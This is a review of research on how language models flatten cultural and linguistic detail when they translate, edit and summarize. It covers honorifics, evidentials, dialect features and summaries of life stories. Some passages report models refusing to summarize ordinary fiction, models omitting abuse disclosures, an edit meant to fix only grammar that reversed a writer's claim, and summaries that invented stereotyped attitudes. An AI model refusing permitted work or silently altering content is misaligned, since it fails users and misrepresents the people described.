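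The same mix-up weakens the study's finding that several models overused honorifics in Bengali, because the study measured the excess against the lower Hindi figure. It also gives the number of test subjects as both 1,000 and 10,000. The study still supports the more modest finding that models used fewer honorifics in Hindi than Wikipedia does, most noticeably when they translated from English, as one would expect if English had removed the cues. There may be no single correct rate, since native speakers in a small follow-up disagreed about which subjects deserved honorifics.

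The right form depends on the kind of text too. Mukherjee and colleagues left out Japanese and Korean after checking 100 articles in each, because the encyclopedia's writers mostly used neutral forms. In conversation, though, Korean speakers show politeness through verb endings. *LoCar* (2026), an evaluation of voice assistants for cars, covers two neighboring levels, *haeyo* (polite) and *hapsyo* (more formal). Language models acting as judges often confused the two, and their agreement with humans was only 0.69. A simple program that checked the endings raised agreement to 0.94. The test covered judging rather than translation, but it means that an AI judge could miss a Korean translation at the wrong level, even though the mistake is easy to detect.

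### Invented genders and extra people

The English singular "they" is also hard to match in other languages. In *Sam said they were tired*, the writer may be avoiding "he" and "she" on purpose. *FairTranslate* (2025) includes 246 English sentences that use it, which Google's Gemma 2 translated into French with four prompts. Some prompts led to more gender-neutral forms, such as the recent French pronoun *iel*, but nearly half of the translations still used a plural. Other models often did worse. A French reader would take the plural to mean that Sam was talking about a group of people, so the translation changes the facts as well as losing the neutral pronoun.

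A well-known problem is that systems translate people as male when the source doesn't specify their sex. In *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?*, Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 study in which language models showed more gender bias than older translation systems, often because they defaulted to masculine forms. They add that better prompts can reduce the bias by up to 12%.

Their own count of 265 gender problems is weak evidence about grammar. Their program compared each translation with a human one and looked for words from a list that appeared in only one of the two, but it ignored pairs whose overall meaning was similar. A translation whose only error was "he" instead of "she" would probably be similar enough for the program to ignore it. A list of gendered words would also miss a masculine ending on an ordinary verb or adjective.

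*M-GATE* (2026) is newer but addresses a different question. Burkert and colleagues had each model translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and then back into English. While choosing the sentences, they found that many failures reported in 2024 and 2025 had largely disappeared, including trouble with numbers, idioms and long chains of pronouns. The most consistent remaining weakness was keeping track of who did what when a passage had two people of the same gender. "She dismissed his concerns" might return as "the concerns were dismissed", which no longer says who dismissed them.

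This method can detect when a translation omits a person, but not when it adds a gender the source didn't specify. If a model translates "I hired a worker" into Russian with a male worker and then back into English, the result is "I hired a worker", which gets a perfect score. An exclusive "we" chosen at random would also return as "we", and an insulting *tú* would return as "you". Burkert and colleagues also told the judges not to penalize changes of register, so lost politeness wouldn't count even if it showed in the English.

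### Grammar in the newest datasets

*M-GATE* covers many of the relevant languages, including Quechua, Japanese, Korean and Dzongkha, a relative of Tibetan. But its translation test starts from English, which has no evidential endings to lose, and it reports results by language rather than by grammatical feature. Translations into the least-resourced languages also have more basic problems. On the harder half of the sentences, Quechua averaged 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.88 for German, which makes lost evidentials a minor worry by comparison. The best recent models did far better, scoring about 0.74 on low-resource languages overall.

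A second task asked models to spot errors in sentences that linguists had built around features English lacks. This could have tested evidentials or honorifics, but again the scores are reported only by language. The linguists also chose sentences that existing models got wrong, so the low scores are a poor guide to how models handle ordinary text.

*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic approach to grammar, which Meta's researchers took when they built a translation system for more than 1,600 languages. Linguists wrote about 600 short paragraphs designed to include 61 grammatical features. These features include every distinction in the table above except grammatical gender, which the linguists covered through a separate checklist. Professional translators then translated the paragraphs into 109 low-resource languages. The collection, called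 MeDLEy, is meant for training models rather than testing them.

MeDLEy supplies missing information in notes attached to the text. In one paragraph, a Spanish speaker asks a chatbot what to take to dinner with the parents of *mi pareja*, "my partner". The note specifies that the partner is male, in case the translator's language requires a gender. Other notes indicate whether an English "we" includes the listener. The translators revised these notes for each intermediate language, removing facts that its grammar already made clear and adding facts that the translation would otherwise lose.

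Alastruey and colleagues do not report how well their models handle each feature because, they explain, low-resource languages lack the labeled test data needed to measure this. They did study retention, the share of a source distinction that can still be recovered, for ten features in 120 paragraphs originally written in Russian or Spanish. People had translated the paragraphs or corrected machine drafts, so the figures are for human-checked translations. Evidential meaning survived in 80% of cases from Russian into English and in all cases from Spanish. But neither Russian nor Spanish has evidential endings, so the translations only had to preserve wording comparable to "apparently", which English also has. The results are therefore little evidence of how well translation preserves the meaning of an evidential verb ending, such as those in Turkish.

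The same study shows that a distinction missing from an English sentence can still be recovered from the surrounding text. Russian writers can put a newly introduced subject after the verb, as in "along the street passed a car". The English translation used the usual order, "a car drove down the street". The Spanish translation, made from the English, put the car after the verb again, because the translator could infer from the story that the car had not been mentioned before. Across the paragraphs, unusual word order survived in 18% of cases from Russian into English but reappeared in 24% of the Spanish versions.

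### When a missing marker matters

Many omissions are harmless because the context supplies the missing information. "We didn't ask you to do that", an example in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025), clearly excludes the listener. If a patient tells a nurse in Indonesian that *kami*, "we but not you", had fish for dinner, the nurse already knows who wasn't there. Turkish storytellers use *-mIş*, a suffix that can mark hearsay, throughout a fairy tale. In English, "once upon a time" already signals that the storyteller didn't witness the events, so a translation doesn't need "apparently" in every sentence.

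The risk is greater when the marker is the only evidence of something the reader needs to know. Suppose a Turkish witness tells the police *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş*, and the translation is "Ahmet saw Ali." If a lawyer later asks whether the witness was there and the witness says no, the answer looks like a retraction, although the witness never claimed to have been present. "Apparently Ahmet saw Ali" would have prevented the misunderstanding. If the witness says *gördü* instead, the translator should write "saw" and let the lawyer ask how the witness knows, since Turkish speakers also use that ending for secondhand news they trust.

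Whether "we" includes the listener could matter just as much in a recorded phone call. If an Indonesian suspect says *Kita harus mengembalikan uang itu*, "We have to return that money", the pronoun suggests that the person on the other end is involved. *Kami* would suggest the opposite. The English sentence fits both, and an investigator who reads only the transcript can't tell that the original was more specific. The translator should add a note, and might also need to mention that some Indonesians use *kita* loosely in casual speech.

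In medicine, the difference between a patient's report and an observation can affect treatment. A Japanese nurse might write that a patient who can't speak is *itagatte iru*, showing signs of pain. The translation "The patient is in pain" is good English, but a doctor may think the patient communicated this. "The patient appears to be in pain" is only slightly longer, and it makes clear that the nurse observed signs of pain, so the doctor knows to look for the cause of those signs.

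Forms of address are harder to convey. When a woman repeats in Spanish what a man said as he stopped her in the street, his use of *tú* may suggest that he knew her or that he was being rude, depending on the country. The English translation, "Where are you going?", suggests neither. An interpreter can add "using the familiar form", which would be tiresome in a novel but is normal in a police statement.

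Translating into English can also add a fact about a person that the original didn't state. Suppose a man applies for asylum because of his relationship with another man, and his statement in Indonesian refers to his partner as *pacar* ("boyfriend or girlfriend") and *dia* ("he" or "she"). If a translation system guesses "she", the English version of his statement will contradict his claim. Repeating "my partner" would avoid the guess until somebody could ask him.

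## Paraphrasing and editing in the same language

An Indian writer who describes Diwali in English may mention *diyas*, the small oil lamps that families light for the festival. An editor can leave the word as it is because the text stays in English. Editing therefore shows more clearly than translation whether language models drop specific concepts when they don't need to.

Almost no one has directly tested whether language models flatten culturally specific concepts when they paraphrase or edit text in the same language. Most researchers have measured related effects, such as whether edited texts sound more alike or what the texts still reveal about their writers.

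### Diwali with and without suggestions

The most direct evidence concerns suggestions that appear while people write. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. While writing, 65 participants chosen at random saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing tab.

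The researchers turned each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared pieces on the same topic. The average similarity between Indian and American writing was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, where 1 is the maximum. Writing also became more alike within each country. The suggestions moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing (0.22 standard deviations) more than they moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing (0.12), though both effects were small.

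Part of this imbalance may come from the Indian participants' heavier use of the tool. Suggestions supplied 53% of their text and 42% of the Americans'. But the suggestions were also skewed toward Western culture. The first food that GPT-4o offered was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Three of the 36 Indians who had suggestions chose sushi as a favorite food, while none of the 24 who wrote unaided did.

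The Diwali essays show the kind of detail that may have been lost. One unaided writer mentions worshipping the goddess Laxmi, honoring cows, lighting earthen lamps and setting off firecrackers over four days. A writer with suggestions describes new clothes, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". Similarly, an unaided writer on biryani mentions the Malabar style, nutmeg and a date chutney, while one with suggestions praises "rich flavors and spices".

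But different people wrote these essays, so the second Diwali writer may never have meant to mention Laxmi. That writer also kept the word *diyas*, and the second biryani writer named the Hyderabadi version. Another writer who had suggestions explained that Pongal, a South Indian harvest festival, honors the sun god, named its three days and mentioned *kolams*, patterns that people draw on the ground. That essay is at least as specific as the unaided essay the researchers compare it with.

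Agarwal and colleagues also report that fewer Indians chose an Indian public figure when they had suggestions (44% against 54%), but their own list of names contradicts this. The list has 16 different Indian figures for the group with suggestions, and counting each figure once gives 16 out of 36, or 44%. But five people chose the actor Shah Rukh Khan and four chose the former president A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, so 23 of the 36 participants, or 64%, picked an Indian.

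The evidence about style is stronger. The researchers trained a program to tell Indian from American requests for leave. It was right 83% of the time on emails written without suggestions and 60% of the time on emails written with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. These emails had little to do with food or festivals, so the change was probably in how people wrote. A grammar checker found similar reductions in errors in both countries, so correcting mistakes doesn't explain the change alone.

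### When an edit changes the claim

Researchers can see exactly what an edit removes by comparing it with the finished draft. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Experts had commented on each draft and the students had revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, and asked for five kinds of revision, from fixing the grammar to expanding the argument.

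The students made fairly small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when told to make minimal edits. In one draft, a student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America was not ready. The edit reversed the student's reason, so that it now undermines the conclusion, and removed the "perhaps," although neither change corrects any grammar.

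The experts' comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording, may explain some of this. The models received them even when the instruction was to correct grammar, so a model that changed an argument may have been following the comments, as the students were supposed to do. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when somebody pastes in a draft and asks only for a grammar check.

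Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side, and heavy users more often felt that the essay wasn't in their own voice. But participants chose how much to use the model, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

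Neither experiment tested cultural concepts, and their topics, self-driving cars and money, didn't require the writers to use any culture-specific items. The results show that an edit can read well and still change what the author claimed, so fluency is not evidence that the model kept a word like *diya*. They don't measure how often a model would replace such a word.

### Losses that a reader can and can't undo

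Some changes do little harm because the reader can reverse them. Suppose an editor changes "lorry" to "truck" throughout the letters of someone who never wrote "truck". A reader who knows about the change can restore every "lorry". But if the editor changes both "diya" and "candle" to "light", even a reader who knows about the change can't tell which lights were diyas.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, call the first kind of loss a *shift* and the second a *collapse*. Their test, named MEZZO, measures how well a reader can still judge a writer's hostility, politeness, irony and other attitudes after a model has polished the message. They used English messages that people had already rated, and asked four small downloadable models to polish each one without changing its meaning. Another program, trained to predict the human ratings, then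 read both versions. Retention compares how well its readings matched the ratings:

Retention = (match after polishing) / (match before polishing)

Chen and Chen also translated every message into German and back. Back-translation rewords a message but isn't meant to improve it, so it helps separate the effect of polishing from that of rewording alone.

| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Back-translation |
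|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text changed | 10% | 25% | 36% | 21% |
| Hostility retained | 94% | 76% | 42% | 92% |
| Politeness retained | 97% | 90% | 67% | 89% |
| Irony retained | 101% | 100% | 101% | 97% |
| Topic retained | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Figures above 100% mean that the program did slightly better on the polished messages. Back-translation kept between 89% and 100% of each of the six attitudes studied. The fairest comparison is with Qwen2.5-7B, which changed a similar amount of text but kept much less of the hostility. The two showed no real difference on politeness, so the evidence that polishing does more damage than ordinary rewording is clearest for hostility.

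Much of the hostility was in words that we would expect an editor to remove. Llama-3.1-8B deleted profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it. It turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which keeps the prediction but drops the insult and any mention of a person.

To see how much of the loss was a shift rather than a collapse, Chen and Chen retrained the reading program on polished messages. For hostility under Llama-3.1-8B, the program's ratings had correlated with human ratings at 0.83 on the originals and 0.35 on the polished versions. Retraining raised the second figure to 0.53, recovering 39% of the loss. For politeness, it recovered 54%. The researchers count the rest as collapse, but this is only what one program couldn't recover. All the readers in the study were models, and a person who knew the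 sender might do better.

The study didn't test cultural concepts, so these percentages don't apply to them, but the distinction does. For example, writing "uncle" for both the Hindi *mama* and *chacha* is a collapse, because a reader who knows the rule still can't tell which uncle was meant. The high scores for topic don't show that cultural concepts survive, because an essay about Diwali is still about a festival if its diyas are changed to candles. The back-translation scores don't show that translation is safe for such words either, because German and English are closely related and nobody chose the messages for their kin terms or evidentials.

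When Chen and Chen told models to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation and to change nothing else, Qwen3-14B altered 3% of the text and Llama-3.1-8B altered 6%, and both kept at least 98% of every attitude. Their most damaging request was to make the text "more professional". Llama-3.1-8B then changed 63% of the text and kept only 42% of the politeness signal. The contrast between the grammar results and the self-driving essays suggests that the wording of the request matters, and so does whatever else the model receives with it.

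### What edited prose reveals about its author

The newest models tested also make writers sound more alike. For *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (March 2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. All three moved 13 measures of style in the same direction. When asked to improve a story, they used on average 31% fewer contractions and 9% fewer first-person pronouns. The stories became harder to tell apart, even though each one's vocabulary became more varied. A program that matched rewritten stories to their originals by style was correct for 14% of GPT-5.4's versions and less than 2% of the other two models'.

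Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by about a third. Here too the study measured style, not concepts, and a model can change the style of a text while keeping its culturally specific concepts. In one of the study's examples, GPT-5.4 made a teenager's account of a breakup more formal but kept "Year 9", a British and Australian name for a school year, instead of substituting an American grade.

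An author's background can also show in the phrasing. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, asked GPT-4o to identify the first language of 450 English learners from their essays, choosing from nine languages. It was right for 88.9% of the original essays and 84.2% after a system made only the necessary corrections. Accuracy fell to 64.9% after GPT-4o-mini corrected the grammar with no limit on its edits, and to 28.7% after a paraphrase.

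One Hindi speaker often introduced a point with "As we know". The phrase remained after both kinds of correction but appeared less often in the paraphrase. The researchers had masked names and non-English words before the test, so a word like *diya* could not help GPT-4o or be counted as a loss. They noticed that stories about the writer's own customs were hard to neutralize, which suggests that rewriting changes phrasing more easily than content.

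Native speakers' writing can lose such traces as well. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained a program to guess researchers' first language from their abstracts, with British and American English as separate options. It recognized 56% of British abstracts from 2015 or earlier, but only 11% after GPT-4o rewrote them, and it labeled more of the rewritten abstracts as American. Language models don't fully explain why researchers sound alike, however. In abstracts that nobody had rewritten for the experiment, the program's accuracy dropped most between the years before 2016 and the period from 2016 to 2022, before most researchers had such models.

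In an earlier test, described in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite texts by people whose age, gender, politics and personality were known. They then used programs trained on original texts to guess those traits from the rewrites. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for age group fell from 0.35 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 expected from guessing. The score for gender fell from 0.69 to 0.62, still above the roughly 0.50 expected from guessing.

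The mistakes followed a pattern. For example, the programs more often mistook rewritten texts by Republicans for texts by Democrats. Sourati and colleagues didn't retrain their programs on rewritten texts, so some of this loss may be a shift that a reader could learn to correct.

### Indian, Nigerian and African American English

Paraphrasing within English can still mean moving between national varieties of it. An office worker in India might write "Kindly do the needful", meaning "please do whatever is necessary", and ask a colleague to "revert back", meaning "reply". Indian English also has *prepone*, to move something to an earlier time, and Singaporean English has *chope*, to reserve a seat, often by leaving a packet of tissues on it. Changing *chope* to "reserve" keeps the basic meaning but makes it sound like a restaurant booking.

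In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) searched for 108 expressions and constructions of this kind in emails, social media posts and news articles from India, Singapore and Nigeria. They then asked five small downloadable models to make the texts more professional and grammatically correct. The models removed 53% of the expressions overall, including 72% of the politeness markers, such as "kindly" and "respected sir", but only 37% of the distinctive vocabulary.

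The researchers also report a much lower average loss of about 10%. This average seems to include many texts that had none of the expressions to begin with, since the 1,490 texts contain only 624 of them. The ranking of the models is also doubtful. Qwen3-8B removed the fewest expressions, yet its versions were the least similar in meaning to the originals. A model that keeps more of the wording should normally score higher on similarity, so some of Qwen3-8B's outputs may have contained something other than an edited text.

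Navneet and colleagues argue that in India "kindly" expresses respect for rank and "please" doesn't. But they didn't ask speakers of these varieties to judge the results, and a program that searches for listed phrases can't detect whether the replacement conveys the same respect in another way. The study is better evidence that small models remove these phrases than of what readers lose. It didn't include any of the leading closed models.

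African American English offers a clearer case of lost meaning, although nobody seems to have published a comparable editing test for it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) evaluates models on recognizing the dialect's features and writing the next turn in a conversation, not on editing. One such feature is the *be* that marks a habitual action. If someone asks where a man is and his sister answers "He be at the shop", she means that he is usually there. An editor who "corrects" this to "He is at the shop" changes her meaning to say that he is there now.

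Researchers can also blur the distinction between what is happening now and what happens habitually. *Say It Another Way* (2025), which audits models by rewording questions, includes instructions for converting standard American English into African American English. The instructions correctly describe *be* as habitual and require the meaning to stay the same, but their example changes "I am at the office" to "I be at the office". Without more context, the original means that the speaker is at the office now, while the reworded version means that the speaker is there most days.

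### When the writer wants standard prose

People who ask a model to polish an email usually want it to sound like other people's emails. Someone who asks for help with an angry message may be glad to lose the hostility, even if the recipient learns less about the sender's mood. Hiding an author's age or first language can also protect them from discrimination. A client in Chicago may think "revert back" means returning to an earlier version, in which case "reply" conveys the writer's meaning better.

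Some variation can also be corrected without losing any meaning the writer would miss. One learner in the first-language study wrote that every English learner "searches the way how to learn english". The minimal correction, "searches for the way to learn English", keeps the writer's meaning. GPT-4o-mini's paraphrase changed more, replacing the learners' aim with "ways to improve their skills". This is still acceptable because the sentence has already mentioned English, but it makes a specific aim needlessly vague.

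*The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, takes the stricter view that dialects express identity and cultural knowledge "in ways that standard varieties cannot capture". That claim is too strong for the habitual *be*, because "He is usually at the shop" conveys the same fact. The claim is more convincing about identity, since the standard sentence no longer shows that the speaker uses African American English. Whether that matters is mostly up to the speaker, who might want the standard version in a job application and her own words in a memoir.

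An editor asked for standard prose may change a text's form but not its facts. One way to tell whether an edit changes the facts is to ask whether speakers would use the two versions in different situations, as Spanish speakers would with a long meal and a long *sobremesa*. Changing "He be at the shop" to "He is at the shop" changes the facts, because the first means he is regularly there and can be true while he is at home. Changing "searches the way" to "searches for the way" changes only the form. Changing "kindly" to "please" is harder to judge without asking Indian office workers.

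Writers who ask a model to edit their draft can compare the two versions, which most users of a translation system can't do. But they have to read closely to notice a change in meaning, because "He is at the shop" looks like a routine correction. Writers who accept suggestions as they go have no earlier draft to check. The recipient normally sees only the final text. If the sister's answer is part of a police statement, an officer may go to the shop, not find him, and conclude that she lied.

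## Summaries

Suppose Meera records a memory of her wedding for a family archive. While the groom sat with the priest, her sisters stole his shoes and refused to return them until he paid, a game called *joota chupai* in northern India. He gave them far more than anyone expected, and his father was so annoyed that he didn't speak to Meera's family for a year.

A model asked for a one-sentence summary might write "A quarrel at Meera's wedding kept the two families apart for a year." This omits the shoe-stealing game, but a summary that short has to omit some details. The model might instead write "A traditional ceremony at Meera's wedding kept the two families apart for a year." This flattens the game, since "a shoe-stealing game" would have taken no more space than "a traditional ceremony". It also suggests that the families disagreed about religion.

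A summary has to leave out most of its source, so omitting a custom is weak evidence of flattening. A fair test would measure whether models drop or generalize culture-specific details more often than other details of equal importance, in summaries of the same length. No published study seems to have done this, although several have tested parts of the process.

### Two places where a detail can disappear

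Meera's game can disappear when the model decides what to include, or when it chooses words for something it has included.

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examines which information models prioritize when they summarize. The researchers had 13 models from 2023 and 2024 summarize medical abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They took whatever remained in the shortest summaries to be what a model treats as most important. Each model's priorities hardly changed from one run to the next, but they correlated only weakly with experts' ratings of importance (0.24 on average). For example, physicians rated significant statistical results 5 out of 5, while the models' summaries implied a rating of 2.5. The experts often disagreed with each other, so their ratings are not a firm standard.

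The models' own ratings of what was important had a correlation of at most 0.56 with what their summaries included, so the ratings don't reliably predict a summary's content. The models also did not simply drop whatever was unusual. Only 26% of the medical abstracts discussed adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts mentioned them fairly consistently. However, an uncommon topic in a familiar kind of document is very different from an unfamiliar custom, and these technical texts contained few customs, if any.

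The second step can go wrong even when there is plenty of room. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Lucy, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) had four small models retell passages of up to 250 words from novels. They wanted general language because it helps a program group passages by theme. For passages about social class, the program's typical words were "money" and "work" when it was run on the originals, but "financial" and "economic" when it was run on the models' summaries. The retellings averaged between about 105 and 170 words, depending on the model and the instruction, so lack of space can't fully explain the change. The prompt said that the reader was a literary scholar, which may have encouraged abstraction. Still, a model that replaces "money" with "financial" could easily reduce stolen shoes to "a wedding tradition".

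### Life stories of Black and white Americans

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how summaries represent people from different groups. It used 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described their lives as chapters of a book. Each account was about 3,500 words long. Three small downloadable models from 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B) summarized every account five times, in five to seven sentences. The researchers instructed the models to focus on how the person finds meaning in life and then to list the person's core values.

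The summaries reused the speakers' own words about equally for all groups, but how closely they matched the originals in meaning varied more. Llama-3B's summaries were closer in meaning for white men than for Black men or women, and Llama-8B's were closer for white men than for white women. Qwen's were least close for Black men.

The researchers measured emotional tone with word lists and a program that scores how warm or competent a text makes somebody sound. Compared with the interviews, the summaries tended to make white men's stories more positive than those of other groups and to raise their competence scores the most. All three models raised Black men's warmth scores. The summaries also put more emphasis on work for Black women and on leisure for white women. Subbiah and colleagues note that many of these shifts were small. They also made so many comparisons that some differences probably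 arose by chance.

The most common values in the lists were resilience, family and personal growth. A prompt about finding meaning invites such answers, so their frequency is weak evidence that language models default to them. The lists also kept at least one real difference between groups. Faith appeared more often for Black interviewees, 71% of whom had described themselves as very spiritual, compared with 26% of white interviewees.

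A second experiment isolated the effect of race and gender. The researchers gave the models the same interviews, adding only one sentence such as "The interviewee is a Black man." Llama-8B then listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. All three models became less likely to credit Black men with self-awareness or personal growth.

Three psychology students who already worked with the interviews read eight of them in full, two from each combination of race and gender. They scored the summaries from 1 to 4 for accuracy and for how competent the person seemed, and recorded any stereotypes.

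| | Llama-8B | Llama-3B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Black interviewees | 2.92 | 2.88 | 2.71 |
| Accuracy, white interviewees | 3.33 | 2.54 | 2.71 |
| Competence, Black interviewees | 2.79 | 3.33 | 2.96 |
| Competence, white interviewees | 3.67 | 3.46 | 2.92 |
| Racial stereotypes, Black interviewees | 21% | 8% | 21% |
| Racial stereotypes, white interviewees | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama-8B's summaries were more accurate for white interviewees, Llama-3B's were more accurate for Black interviewees, and Qwen's showed no difference. With four interviewees of each race, one unusual story could change these averages considerably. The findings on stereotypes were more consistent. The students found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black interviewees, and for all three models they found gender stereotypes more often in summaries of men than of women.

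One Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities and having few positive encounters with white people. A summary reported this as "hatred for white people". This goes beyond flattening, because it turns the speaker's circumstances into an attitude the speaker had not expressed. A researcher who read only the summary might record that person as hostile.

In another case, a man described doing well at school before family problems contributed to his addiction. The summary left out his early success and said that his whole life had revolved around addiction. The students also reported that summaries repeatedly omitted the death of one interviewee's brother, and didn't mention the childhood sexual abuse that a woman had discussed in depth. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have led models to avoid mentioning the abuse.

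The study can't show how common such omissions were. It originally included questions about coverage, but the students thought the summaries were meant to cover the entire interviews, so the researchers had to discard those answers, along with comments based on the same misunderstanding.

One pair of summaries in the study shows why the summaries being compared need to be the same length. A person's summary of a woman's story mentions childhood holiday celebrations that seemed to last for weeks, and a first job that she turned down because the training overwhelmed her. In Llama-8B's much shorter summary, the celebrations become "family gatherings", and she excels as a secretary. The model may have left out the first job for lack of space. But "family gatherings" is no shorter than "long holidays", so lack of space probably doesn't explain why the holidays were lost.

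Privacy rules prevented the researchers from sending the interviews to outside companies, so they couldn't test the leading closed models. They suggest that larger models may be more biased, because Llama-8B's summaries contained more stereotypes than Llama-3B's. But that comparison involves only two small models, and the larger one was also more accurate, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The study also didn't count customs or culture-specific terms. It does show that a summary can misrepresent a person from one group even when the interview and summary are both in English.

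### What summaries of fiction leave out

Writers are well placed to notice what a summary of their own work misses. For *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama-2-70B summarized 25 unpublished stories, and the stories' nine writers judged the summaries of their own work. All three models made factual mistakes in more than half of their summaries. GPT-4 and Claude produced excellent summaries about half the time.

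The writers could mark a passage as "vague" if it covered something important without enough detail, which is close to a category for flattening. The researchers report that the models had trouble being specific, but the researchers didn't separate cultural details from others. The writers also couldn't mark something that was missing entirely. Claude refused to summarize two of the stories, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery, so content restrictions can also affect summaries of fiction. These models are now three years old, and their error rates are mainly of historical interest.

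*FABLES* (2024), a study of book-length summaries, sorts readers' complaints about omissions into characters, events, relationships, themes and "attributes". A missing custom would probably count as an attribute, along with many other kinds of detail, so the totals can't show whether summaries omit customs unusually often.

*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 English-language novels with summaries written by nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human summaries contained 8.9 names of people, places, organizations and similar things per hundred words, while the models averaged between 6.8 and 8.5.

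The shortfall arose partly because half the prompts gave only the book's title and author. With the full text, the models named people almost as often as the human writers did, at 4.2 to 4.4 times per hundred words compared with 4.5. But they used 16% to 21% fewer names of other kinds, which suggests that models keep characters more reliably than details of their setting. The evidence is tentative because the overall difference in names was mostly statistically significant only for the title-only prompts. Counting names would also usually miss customs like *joota chupai*.

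GPT-5.4's summaries were longer on average than the human ones and skipped fewer chapters, but still had only 7.0 names per hundred words. Its sentences also covered more chapters each, which Hicke and colleagues take as a sign of a more general summary.

People's summaries covered a novel fairly evenly, while most models' summaries concentrated on the ending, especially when the models had the full text. A model might therefore omit a wedding in the middle of a book because of its position, regardless of the customs involved.

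Famous books pose another problem for testing because a model can summarize them from memory. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compares summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text with summaries they wrote from memory. The summaries from the full text were usually better, but for some works, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, the summaries from memory were often better. If a village has its own version of a famous folktale, a model might fill the summary with details from the version in its training data. Testing with unpublished texts would avoid this problem.

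### Folktales, oral histories and news in other languages

Direct tests outside English are scarce. In *NOVELSUM*, Al-Laith, Conroy and colleagues (2026) had experts judge summaries of late-nineteenth-century Danish and Norwegian novels. Automatic scoring without a human summary for comparison was unreliable on factual accuracy and setting. A lost local detail would most likely matter on these two criteria, so an automatic score could easily miss it.

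Preparing a test can also remove cultural content that the test should measure. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) includes instructions for translators of its test material to replace English idioms with Chinese equivalents and add short explanations of culture-specific items. The translated material therefore can't be used to test whether a summarizer keeps the original idioms, and the explanations may make other items harder to overlook than they were in the original.

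*Leveraging Digitized Newspapers to Collect Summarization Data in Low-Resource Languages* (Dahan, Kidron and Stanovsky, 2026) found that the short teasers editors put on newspaper front pages are a useful source of human summaries. But an editor writing for local readers can name a festival without explaining it, so a teaser is a poor model for an English summary aimed at outsiders.

Oral histories would be ideal for testing summaries because they often contain customs that never reached official records. But *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding* (2025) tests how well models sort such accounts by topic and emotion, not how they summarize them. In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini to tell stories in three Indian traditions, including the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan. Stories from different traditions were fairly similar, with similarity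 scores between 0.52 and 0.66 out of a maximum of 1. However, the models had no source text to summarize.

### A test at equal length

Meera's story could be one half of a controlled comparison. In a second version, the sisters tie tin cans to the groom's car, as some British and American families do, and scratch his father's new paint. The father again stops speaking to her family for a year. Both customs cause the quarrel, appear at the same point and take the same number of words to describe. If models mention the tin cans but turn the shoe-stealing into "a traditional ceremony", the reason can't be that the cans matter more to the story. Researchers should repeat the test in Hindi, for readers who would find the cans stranger. This would show whether models favor what the reader knows or what is common in English.

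Invented stories are tidy, so the experiment would also need real, unpublished accounts. *Reading between the Lines* (2025) offers a way to mark culture-specific items, with categories for material things, social practices and expressions tied to one language. People from the community should check the markings.

To find other details of equal importance, researchers could borrow a method from *GUM-SAGE* (2025), which scores the importance of a person or thing by how many of five summaries mention it. Models wrote four of the five summaries in that project's training data, but here people would have to write all of them, including some people from outside the community. If models wrote some of the summaries, a custom that models usually drop would get a low score, and the comparison would hide that bias.

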